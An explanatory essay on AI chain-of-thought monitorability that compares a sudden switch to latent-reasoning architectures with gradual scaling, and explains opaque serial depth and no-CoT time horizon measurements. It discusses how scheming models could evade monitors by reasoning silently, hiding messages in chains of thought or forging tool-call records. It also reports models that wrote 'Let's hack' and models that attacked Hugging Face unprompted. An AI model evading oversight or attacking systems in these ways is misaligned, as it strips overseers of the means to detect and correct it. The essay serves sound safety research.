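# Will AI reasoning become opaque through a sudden design change or through gradual scaling?

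## Why AI models reason in readable text, and two forecasts of how that ends

A large language model is an AI system that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do the software agents that now write code, browse the web and operate computers for their users. On hard problems, today's leading models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT. People and automated monitors can read it, so it is one of the few places where an observer can see why a model is about to do something. Many safety researchers doubt that this will last. They worry about opaque reasoning, which leaves no trace in text a human could read. They disagree about whether it would come from a sudden change in how developers build models or from slow growth in what models of the present kind can work out without writing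 anything down.

### Tokens, layers and training

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer applies mathematical operations and passes the result to the next. Scott Alexander (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that modern frontier models have around 100 layers. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* reports that one open model, Qwen3-235B, has 94 layers, each with five operations that must happen one after another, for a total of 470. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a single new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again to get the next one. Nearly all frontier models use some version of this design, which is called the transformer.

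Developers train the rules inside the layers rather than writing them by hand, and training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across roughly an internet's worth of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to improve the predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the coming years, gives the simple example of a model that outputs "you" after "Pleased to meet". Predicting harder passages takes knowledge of facts, styles, and how people argue and calculate, so the model learns these too. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well.

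Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems when asked to think out loud. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, are trained by reinforcement learning to write long working on a scratchpad and to make use of it. The grading is mostly based on the outcome and ignores the working. This matters for safety because, when the working isn't graded, training puts no direct pressure on it to look acceptable. The scratchpad can therefore contain things that would cost the model reward if they appeared in its answer, such as an intention to cheat. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly because a company will want to tidy up any text that customers see.

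### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A layer can use what the layers below it have computed for the current token and, through a mechanism called attention, for earlier tokens. Information computed near the top can get back to the bottom only through the token the model writes at the end of the pass, which the next pass reads at the lowest layer.

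A short calculation shows the consequence. The problem is to start with 7, multiply by 3, subtract 5, multiply by 4, add 8, divide by 6, add 13, double the result and subtract 9. The eight results are 21, 16, 64, 72, 12, 25, 50 and 41, and each after the first depends on the one before it. A toy model with four layers, each able to do one operation, gets only as far as 72 in a single pass. If it has to answer at once, it must guess, because four operations remain. If it can write down "72", a second pass can read that note along with the problem and do the last four operations to reach 41.

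Somebody reading the toy model's output would see "72" and then "41", but not the values 21, 16 and 64. A transformer's written reasoning therefore includes only the part of its work that had to carry over from one pass to the next. A longer prompt does not remove the limit on sequential work within a pass. Attention lets a model do more work in parallel across many tokens, but each strand of that work still has to fit between the bottom layer and the top.

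Layers in real models don't each perform exactly one operation, and real models can do short sums without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written reasoning, got every question right on a set of arithmetic problems and on look-ups that chained together as many as ten steps. A frontier model can therefore do far more sequential steps without writing than the toy model can, but the number is still limited. Researchers call this limit opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent computing steps that does not pass through readable text.

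The architecture explains why models must pass information through tokens, but not why those tokens should form English a person can follow. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. The usual explanation for why models mostly don't is pretraining. A system that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words as humans do, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* takes this tendency as the main reason that chains of thought are intelligible. The tendency is strong but has exceptions. Alexander mentions models that mix English with Chinese and others that drift into their own jargon.

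### A safety opportunity that its own advocates call fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is the standard statement of why readable reasoning matters. Its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities and non-profits. The paper gives two reasons why an observer can learn something from a chain of thought.

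One reason models reason in readable text is necessity. A hard enough task takes more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform, so a transformer has to use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it stores there. If the most dangerous acts are also hard tasks, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's servers unnoticed, then the planning for them should appear in the chain of thought. The other reason is propensity, since models often write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in the chain of thought before doing so, sometimes when it was far from clear that they needed to write it down.

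Necessity is a much stronger safeguard than propensity. Propensity is a habit, and Korbak and colleagues expect that a more capable model might drop it, for instance because it has learned that somebody reads its reasoning, or because training penalised long chains of thought. Necessity applies whatever the model's habits, but it ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part could be short enough to stay inside a forward pass, leaving only the harmless-looking part in the text.

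The paper lists several ways these two reasons can weaken. Heavier reinforcement learning, which rewards only results, may let the text drift from legible English. Developers may start grading the chain of thought itself, for brevity or politeness, and so teach models to write what graders like. New architectures might let models reason at length in internal states without putting any of it into words. The last danger, which the paper mentions in only one sentence of its limitations section, is that as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will force them to write out their reasoning.

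Monitoring of this kind has already been useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

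### Opaque reasoning and scheming

The worry behind much of this work is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims of its own. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) described it as performing well in training in order to gain power later, and put its probability at 25% for goal-directed AIs that are produced by baseline training methods and sophisticated enough to scheme. To scheme competently, an AI would have to work out what its overseers check, tell tests from real use, judge when a hidden action is worth the risk, and keep its deceptions consistent over many tasks. That takes long serial reasoning, and as long as the AI has to do that reasoning in text, a monitor can find the plan in a log. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, therefore calls opaque reasoning ability "a key risk factor for scheming". It may also be the last prerequisite to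 arrive, though this is inferred from how advanced the others are and nobody has demonstrated it. Models sometimes recognise that they are under evaluation, as Korbak and colleagues note, and Pachocki describes them as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, but they have mostly lacked a way to plan at length without writing the plan in readable text. The inference is weaker if scheming takes little planning, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning.

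Unreadable reasoning could help a model hide scheming without giving it a motive to scheme. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, and says the estimate might have been about 25% in 2022. Some of the reasons for the lower estimate would still hold if chains of thought became unreadable.

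### The two forecasts

The first forecast is that developers choose to switch to an architecture built for latent reasoning, or neuralese, in which the model carries its reasoning from step to step as internal numerical states instead of words. In the toy sum, the numbers standing for 72 would go straight from the top layer back to the bottom, and the model would continue to 41 without writing anything in between. The effect could be abrupt, because the number of layers no longer limits a model that can feed its internal states back to itself, and the length of its silent reasoning might multiply from one release to the next. The company's engineers would know when the switch happened because they have to build it, but outsiders might not. In *AI 2027*, the first model with the new design stays inside the company that made it.

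The second forecast, scaling drift, involves no such decision. Developers keep making transformers larger and training them better, and each generation does more within a forward pass. The toy model grows to eight layers, or its four layers learn to do two operations each, and it stops writing "72" in the scratchpad because it no longer needs to. On this view, reasoning gradually becomes opaque as a by-product of progress that developers want anyway. This would also be harder to notice, because the model would still write a chain of thought in good English while doing a growing share of the work outside it. Somebody would have to measure the change, for example by the no-CoT time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time with no written reasoning.

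*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, expects a sudden switch to architectures that reason internally. In its scenario, automated AI researchers help make the breakthrough in March 2027, and it forecasts that by April 2027 the switch will offer a much better tradeoff than it did in 2025. If the switch does not come, it says, models might learn to think in efficient artificial languages, or to pass subtle messages in chains of thought that training has made presentable. It is also possible that the AIs that first automate AI research will still think in mostly faithful English. Korbak puts a similar emphasis on the switch, calling a move to such architectures "probably most worrying" in the 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, also treats the switch as a risk to guard against. Its brief *Chain of Thought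 Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, though a developer that did so could still see its models' reasoning become opaque gradually through scaling.

The forecast of gradual change through scaling comes from people who measure or train models. The no-CoT time horizon study fitted a trend to models released from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that the horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That is a slow change, though the same researchers' later estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already well above the trend. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study (Guan, Wang and colleagues), had warned in 2025 that "even continued system scaling" might erode what monitors can see.

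Pachocki goes furthest, writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". None of the three causes Pachocki lists is a change of architecture. One is that better pretraining has made models much smarter without any verbalised reasoning, and only this cause is scaling drift in the strict sense. The other two are that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, some of which developers have to supervise, and that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Someone could therefore accept all three causes and conclude that readable reasoning is declining without a change of architecture, while doubting that silent computation is the main cause.

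Pachocki has a stake in this debate. The essay came out days after press reports that GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers in a loop, a design that many safety researchers regard as a first step towards opaque reasoning. The same week, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Replying to the press reports, Pachocki said that monitoring might well get harder but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Kokotajlo answered that other companies might take such designs further even if OpenAI does not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A year earlier, both had put their names to the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

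## Measuring the computation between readable steps

A design switch and scaling drift would both increase how much sequential work a model can do between pieces of readable text, but by very different amounts. Layer counts are a poor measure of that work because engineers have no agreed definition of a layer. A step that rescales the numbers could count as a separate layer or as part of its neighbour, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a simple one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind, proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It is based on an idea from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and other resources a problem needs.

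### Circuit depth

In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, with no loops. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, a gate can add two numbers, multiply them, pick the larger, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates off that path don't add to the depth, because they can run at the same time as the gates on it. Depth therefore measures work that has to happen in order and doesn't count the large amount that a transformer does in parallel.

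For example, a small network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, which takes two gates in a row. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the results and applies the function. The four multiplications run side by side, so they count as one gate. A gate can add only two numbers, so adding four takes two rounds, and the second hidden layer takes four gates in all. The output unit only multiplies and adds, which takes three more gates, so the network's depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

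Adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. A sum of a thousand numbers takes 10 rounds and a sum of a million takes 20, so making a network wider hardly changes its depth.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the function's depth is the depth of the shallowest one. The definition needs some limit on circuit size, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input could replace almost any long computation. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers write down one circuit that computes the same function and measure its depth. Every published figure is therefore an upper bound.

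Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole answer, with all its forward passes, as one large circuit and mark the points whose contents a person can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't go through a marked point. If every token counts as readable, each path stops at the next token, so the opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass, however long the chain of thought becomes. If the model instead passes unreadable internal states from one step to the next, the path continues through all of them.

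Complexity theory gives some reason to think this number matters. Under conjectures that most specialists accept, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions over time when outcomes are uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. However, the underlying theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not establish what a model with a depth of 5,000 or 10,000 can plan in a given situation.

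### What counts as readable

The figure depends heavily on which points researchers mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Researchers can test whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of a point alone. They can also check whether training rewarded the model for imitating human writing at that point, since this is the usual explanation for why models use words as people do.

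Redwood Research turned the argument from training into a fixed rule, and its version of the measure is NLS depth. A set of outputs counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce those outputs by imitating material that humans understand. The category is generous and includes code, images and the output of other models that qualify.
- Every output belongs to that original vocabulary. A developer who adds new tokens with no meaning in any human language, or who lets the model pass along a list of numbers beside its words, breaks this condition.
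- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

The ban on reinterpreting tokens closes a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in internal states, train a translator to turn each state into a long block of text and back, and point out that all the reasoning passes through text. But the translator would have been rewarded for storing each state accurately in the text, so the words could stand for anything.

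Backpropagation sends a signal backwards from an error to find how each internal setting should change. Redwood Research also points out that in today's models, this signal does not cross from one forward pass into the one before it, because picking a token is an all-or-nothing choice. If it did, training could turn each token into whatever was most useful to the next layer, regardless of human meaning.

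Ordinary training after pretraining does not break these rules. Reinforcement learning may leave a chain of thought full of fragments and private jargon, and a developer may penalise its length or even grade its content, but the tokens still count as readable. Redwood Research made this choice so that anyone who knows the architecture, the training plan and the intended use can work out the NLS depth before training begins, when nobody can predict whether the text will stay legible. A legibility requirement would also give developers a reason to train chains of thought to look like clean English, which could make the text less faithful to the model's reasoning. A "readable" token in NLS depth is therefore one that started out as human language, whether or not a person can follow it.

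DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, shows how much the measured depth can depend on whether material is marked as readable. The model starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it settles. Between revisions it passes on the draft text and a set of numerical vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 608,016 if this material is opaque, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model from which DeepMind adapted DiffusionGemma. If the material is readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

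To choose between the two figures, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to conveying its few most likely tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests held up when they kept eight tokens per position, or only the tokens with a probability above 3%. With the 3% cut-off, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text or at nearby words. They concluded that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary model. Redwood Research still classes it as a high-depth design, because training never gave the vectors a clear link to human language. Redwood also expects methods for decoding internal states to work less well as models get bigger. So two groups using the same definition can reach figures for the same model that differ by a factor of about 26. The experiments are the better guide to the current DiffusionGemma, but they can't show whether a successor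 trained with much more reinforcement learning would be as easy to decode. Engels and colleagues warn that it might not be.

### Working the formula

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d (the hidden size) is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean "round up". Nearly everything in the formula comes from adding up long lists. Each layer does four sums over roughly d numbers, one after another, and one sum over all the tokens in the text. Of the remaining 17, 7 comes from comparing tokens with one another in the attention step, 2 from a part of each layer that is usually four times as wide as d, and 8 from small operations.

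GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, a hidden size of 12,288 and room for 2,048 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 12,288 rounds up to 14 and that of 2,048 is 11, so each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 11 + 17 = 84, and the 96 layers give a total depth of 8,064. Making room for about a million tokens, roughly 500 times as many, changes the 11 to 20 and raises the depth by 11%, to 8,928. Doubling the hidden size would add less than 5%. Doubling the number of layers is the only ordinary change that doubles the depth.

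Now suppose the same model, at the million-token length, takes 1,000 reasoning steps in internal states before it writes anything readable. Each step is a pass with a depth of 8,928 that feeds directly into the next, so the total depth is 1,000 × 8,928, or about 8.9 million. With only ten such steps, the total depth would be 89,280.

The measured depth depends on what a single gate is allowed to do. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator that misses some shortcuts. Redwood Research allows a gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, which merges several steps into one, and gets 1,954 for the same model, close to the 1,976 given by the approximate formula. Depths are comparable only when calculated by the same method, so Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture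 on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

### How fast depth has grown

As of November 2026, Redwood Research knew of no open-source model that reasons in written text and has an NLS depth above 17,000. The depth of closed models is secret, but Redwood's researchers would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep. Open models have not become much deeper in recent years, and developers have increased sequential computation mainly by letting models write more text.

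Redwood Research also estimated that among open models, depth rises roughly as the 0.26 power of active parameters (the internal settings a model uses on each token), so a model 16 times larger is about twice as deep. Under a common rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data, size grows as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as about the eighth root. Compute for frontier models has been rising fivefold a year. The eighth root of 5 is 1.22, so depth would grow 22% a year and double every three to four years. At that pace, ordinary scaling would take about 34 years to match the thousandfold increase from 1,000 latent steps.

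Developers can also enlarge a model without deepening it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters are divided into many groups, and each token uses only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on one such model, with 91 billion parameters of which 11 billion are active, and got a depth of 4,096. Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters on each token, had a depth of 11,268. Gemma has 48 layers and the mixture-of-experts model has 28, so the comparison is between two particular designs, but it does show that total size is a poor guide to depth.

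Two recent Chinese models stand out from the open-model trend. Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a repetitive rescaling routine that runs twice in each of its 61 layers and adds about 100 to the depth each time, or about 12,200 in total. The routine handles only 16 numbers and contains nothing learned, so it could not contain hidden reasoning, and Redwood Research calls the high score a flaw in its own measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is deeper than its size would suggest because some of its layers carry a running internal summary from token to token, which Redwood Research considers somewhat concerning for monitoring.

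Slow growth in depth is only partly reassuring about scaling drift. NLS depth would show a design switch at once, but it captures only the part of scaling drift that comes from adding layers. Doubling the toy model's layers would double its depth, but teaching its existing layers to do two operations each would leave the depth unchanged. Either change would remove the written "72". Redwood Research says that training a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass doesn't change its NLS depth.

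### Which designs raise depth

| Change to the model or its use | Effect on NLS depth |
|---|---|
| More written reasoning, notes kept as text, text messages between agents | None, apart from the small cost of a longer text |
| Training that packs several written steps into one pass | None |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens between revisions | Little or none |
| Layers with a running internal summary (Mamba, DeltaNet) | Moderate increase |
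| Looped transformer that repeats the whole pass k times per token | Multiplied by k |
| Reasoning in internal states, or in invented tokens | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Memory stored as internal states | Grows with each round of reading and writing, with no fixed limit |

Mamba and DeltaNet are among the moderate cases even though both carry unreadable information from one token to the next. In a classic recurrent network, carrying information this way makes depth grow in proportion to the length of the text. But Mamba and DeltaNet use simple enough updates that a mathematically equivalent calculation can process many tokens in parallel. Depth depends on the function, not on how the developer runs it, so their depth is that of the shallower, parallel calculation.

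Looped transformers are harder to classify. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, which is within the range of ordinary models, but the same design could loop many more times. In one variant, the early loops for a new token can also read stored results from later loops on previous tokens. Redwood Research notes that depth then grows with every token, even if each token gets only a few loops.

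The groups also disagree about a method in which the model passes on a weighted blend of several candidate words instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call the blend readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens and training has not changed. Redwood Research would not, because such blends did not appear in pretraining and do not correspond to anything in human language. Its count therefore groups the method with full latent reasoning.

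### How much depth is too much

Nobody has established how much computation between readable steps is dangerous, and the proposals differ widely. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, the safety researcher Fabien Roger counts an AI as having text bottlenecks if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through text that at least some people can understand. The text doesn't have to be an honest account of the reasoning. Roger notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to fire, a human brain can do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. The figure of 100,000 was part of the terms of a forecasting question that people could bet on, not a safety standard.

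Roger counts only heavy steps, such as matrix multiplications, as operations. There are four per layer, or about 400 in a forward pass of GPT-3. The same pass has an NLS depth of 8,064, so one of Roger's operations equals about 20 NLS units, and the limit of 100,000 operations equals roughly 2 million. The deepest open models, at 17,000 NLS units, therefore reach less than 1% of the limit. Comparing 17,000 directly with 100,000 would wrongly give about a sixth. The model with 1,000 latent steps would reach about four times the limit.

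Geoffrey Irving, who has been putting such arguments to specialists in circuit complexity, thinks such limits give very little protection. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, written in September 2026 just after the first reports of OpenAI's looped design, contrasts Irving's view with Roger's. Irving imagined a company defending a looped model by saying that it still writes a token occasionally, with only a shallow circuit in between. The specialists agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Irving wrote that with a depth in the hundreds, "this is a fake bound".

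The essay takes "hundreds" to mean layers, since existing models already do more than a hundred operations per pass. On that reading, today's frontier models, with around 100 layers, would still be close to the level that Irving dismisses. If Irving is right, the depth limit alone never guaranteed that these models would have to write out their plans, and confidence in monitoring them has to come mostly from tests in which they fail at hard tasks when they cannot write out their reasoning.

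The limited evidence favours a threshold much lower than Roger's. The same essay reports that, in experiments on open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon, though it warns that several other factors could have affected the result. If that ratio held, depth growing at 22% a year would be enough to double the horizon about every 16 months. The essay also draws on the Hugging Face attack, in which models forged the records of their own tool calls. A model that can do this needs only enough hidden reasoning to fake one exchange and gain some unmonitored time to think, rather than enough to work out a whole escape plan. The essay's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough for a robust version of this trick, but that 10 or 20 times might be. If GPT-4 is anywhere near GPT-3's 400 operations, 20 times that is about 8,000, far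 below Roger's limit.

### What depth leaves out

A model with a low NLS depth can still write a chain of thought that nobody can follow. One check is to reword the chain of thought without changing what it means to a human reader, and see whether the model still gets the right answer. If its performance drops, it may have been relying on something other than what the words mean. The check is imperfect because rewording can also lower performance when the words have no hidden meaning, for example by removing hedges that the model uses to track uncertainty.

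Readable text may still explain little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. The drafts show that the model changed its answer, but not why. Ordinary chains of thought usually explain more, because they imitate the way people set out an argument. Low depth does not guarantee that another design's text will do the same.

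NLS depth also fails to capture much about how models communicate with each other. Redwood Research points out that when many copies of a deeply recurrent model work together, their NLS depth is nearly the same whether they talk in English or exchange internal states, though exchanging internal states would be much harder to oversee. It therefore proposes a second measure, the total computation done by any group of models that communicate without readable text.

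The main limitation of depth as a measure is that it gives only an upper limit on sequential work, which a model may use well or badly. A gate that adds two numbers in a long sum counts as much as one that does something clever, and better training can fit more reasoning into the same number of gates. The alternative is to test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which is closer to what worries people. Redwood Research recommends such tests in addition to measuring depth, but cautions that the results arrive only after the model exists. It adds that they also depend on how hard testers work to draw out the model's abilities, since a model told to answer at once may perform below its ability, while heavy practice on the test problems may teach it new skills.

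## Gradual growth: reasoning without written steps

Most of the evidence for scaling drift comes from tests that forbid written reasoning. The forecast assumes that each generation of models will reason better without written steps than the last, and that the improvement is regular enough to project. It also assumes that a model with enough of this ability could do its most worrying reasoning where no monitor can read it. There is strong evidence that the ability is growing, but weaker evidence that the growth is regular, and GPT-6 Astra has further weakened the case for regularity.

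### How researchers measure silent reasoning

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing non-profit METR, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert an hour, though the agent itself may take more or less time. METR lets its agents write as much as they like, while the no-CoT time horizon applies the same scale to models that must answer without writing anything first.

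In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, from December 2025, Greenblatt gave models fairly easy competition math problems and required an immediate answer. He estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He also found that recent models did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times or included irrelevant filler tokens, such as a sequence of counting numbers.

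One set of maths problems is a narrow basis for a forecast. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, June 2026) extended the method to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). It used more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, or standard test sets. These covered maths, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools, as well as skills directly relevant to safety, such as hiding messages in ordinary text and reasoning about how to scheme. The headline results come from questions with very short answers, because a model can use a long answer to reason as it writes.

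The team used benchmark-specific prompts and restricted the output format to stop the models from writing out their reasoning. Code was a particular problem because a model can reason in the comments, so the prompts for one coding benchmark banned comments, as well as planning inside print statements.

The team then measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person takes to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no AI. Some benchmarks came with such times, the team ran small trials for others, and for the rest it showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked for estimates. For the second measure, OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, tried each question eight times with written reasoning, and the team recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. The team excluded questions that o3-mini never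 solved.

For each model, the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a question that a human answers in time t, h is the horizon, or the value of t at which p is one half, and b sets how fast p falls as questions get longer. If h is 3 minutes and b is 0.5, the model should solve two thirds of 45-second questions and one third of 12-minute questions. The team repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs to see how much the result varied.

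### A doubling about once a year

| | Human time | o3-mini reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The direction of the trend is well established. It holds when Ward and colleagues leave out any one model, add the longer answers and multi-step tasks, or analyze subjects separately. The doubling time ranges from 246 to 387 days across subjects. The token measure, which doesn't depend on guesses about how long tasks take people, gives a similar pace.

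The pace is much less certain. At the slow end of the interval, models would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. At the fast end, starting from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, they would reach more than half a day. The GPT-5.5 figure is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Using a model to estimate human times adds more uncertainty. When the team kept only questions with measured times, the doubling time hardly changed, at 349 days, but the upper end of its interval rose to 1,883 days, or more than five years.

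Progress has been faster when models can write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with a doubling time of 182 days for METR's software tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Ward and colleagues, time horizons with and without written reasoning rose at similar rates until GPT-4. Most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

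If the time horizon with written reasoning doubles every 182 days and the horizon without it doubles every 373, the ratio between them doubles about once a year. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that models depend more than ever on writing for the hardest work they can do. This is somewhat reassuring about very long projects, but less so about monitoring, which depends on whether a model has to write in order to plan something harmful. A model that can silently do work that would take a human 25 minutes is no easier to monitor if it can also do a month's work in text.

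### How ability grows when depth hardly does

Open models have gained layers only slowly, so most of the improvement in their reasoning without written steps probably has other causes, one of which is knowledge. A model that has memorized that 17 × 23 is 391 can look up the answer in a single step instead of multiplying, and a model that has learned the standard trick for a type of competition problem can skip the derivation. Better pretraining, which lowers perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), adds such knowledge without adding layers.

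Wider layers can also shorten a chain of steps. The toy sum from earlier goes from 7 to 41 in eight steps. A wide enough layer can work on several parts of the sum at once, before the starting number is put in. The first layer merges neighbouring steps into four rules: 3x − 5 (multiply by 3, then subtract 5), 4x + 8, x/6 + 13 and 2x − 9. The second layer merges those into 12x − 12 and x/3 + 17. The third merges those into 4x + 13, and the fourth puts in 7 and gets 41. The toy model previously got only as far as 72 in one pass, but now finishes the sum with the same four layers. A sum of sixteen steps would need only one more layer.

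Each merge takes more arithmetic than one of the original steps, so the layers have to be wider and better trained. The method works here because the steps combine neatly. It would be much less useful for a rule such as "halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one", where the result of each step determines which operation comes next.

Filler tokens offer some evidence that this kind of parallel work matters in real models. The final pass can use whatever the layers computed on these tokens, so they give the model extra workspace, though not extra depth. Commercial models of the GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 generation gained nothing from filler on common tests, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra does. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition maths by about 12 percentage points from a base of 77%, while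 adding only ten numbers raised it by about 2 points. The effect varies by task, and on a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten filler numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

Training can also teach a model to use the depth it already has. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on a simple problem, deciding whether a given digit appears an odd or an even number of times in a list. Without written steps, the models did about as well as chance. Xu and colleagues connect this to theoretical limits on what transformers can compute. But merging counts in pairs would solve the problem for a thousand digits in ten rounds, and the larger model has 64 layers. Much of the failure must therefore come from what the models have learned, which later training could change without changing the design.

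Extra layers probably help, since open models with 1.3 times the layers tend to have double the horizon. But deeper models are usually bigger in every other way too. By Redwood Research's figures, a model with 1.3 times the layers would typically have about 2.7 times the active parameters. The extra width and knowledge, or differences in training data, could account for much of the doubling.

Even if the estimate is correct, added layers don't explain all of the growth in the horizon. For layers alone to double the horizon every 373 days, models would have to become about 30% deeper each year, which is faster than ordinary scaling implies. This is the main reason a limit on depth would not stop scaling drift.

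### GPT-6 Astra runs off the scale

A jump in September 2026 was much larger than projected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured the model's no-CoT horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling every 373 days, that increase should have taken more than three years.

The institute warned that the maths result might be too high because of contamination, meaning that the training data included the test problems or close copies. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models with its written reasoning switched off. This held for tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where a model cannot move its working into tool calls or the reply.

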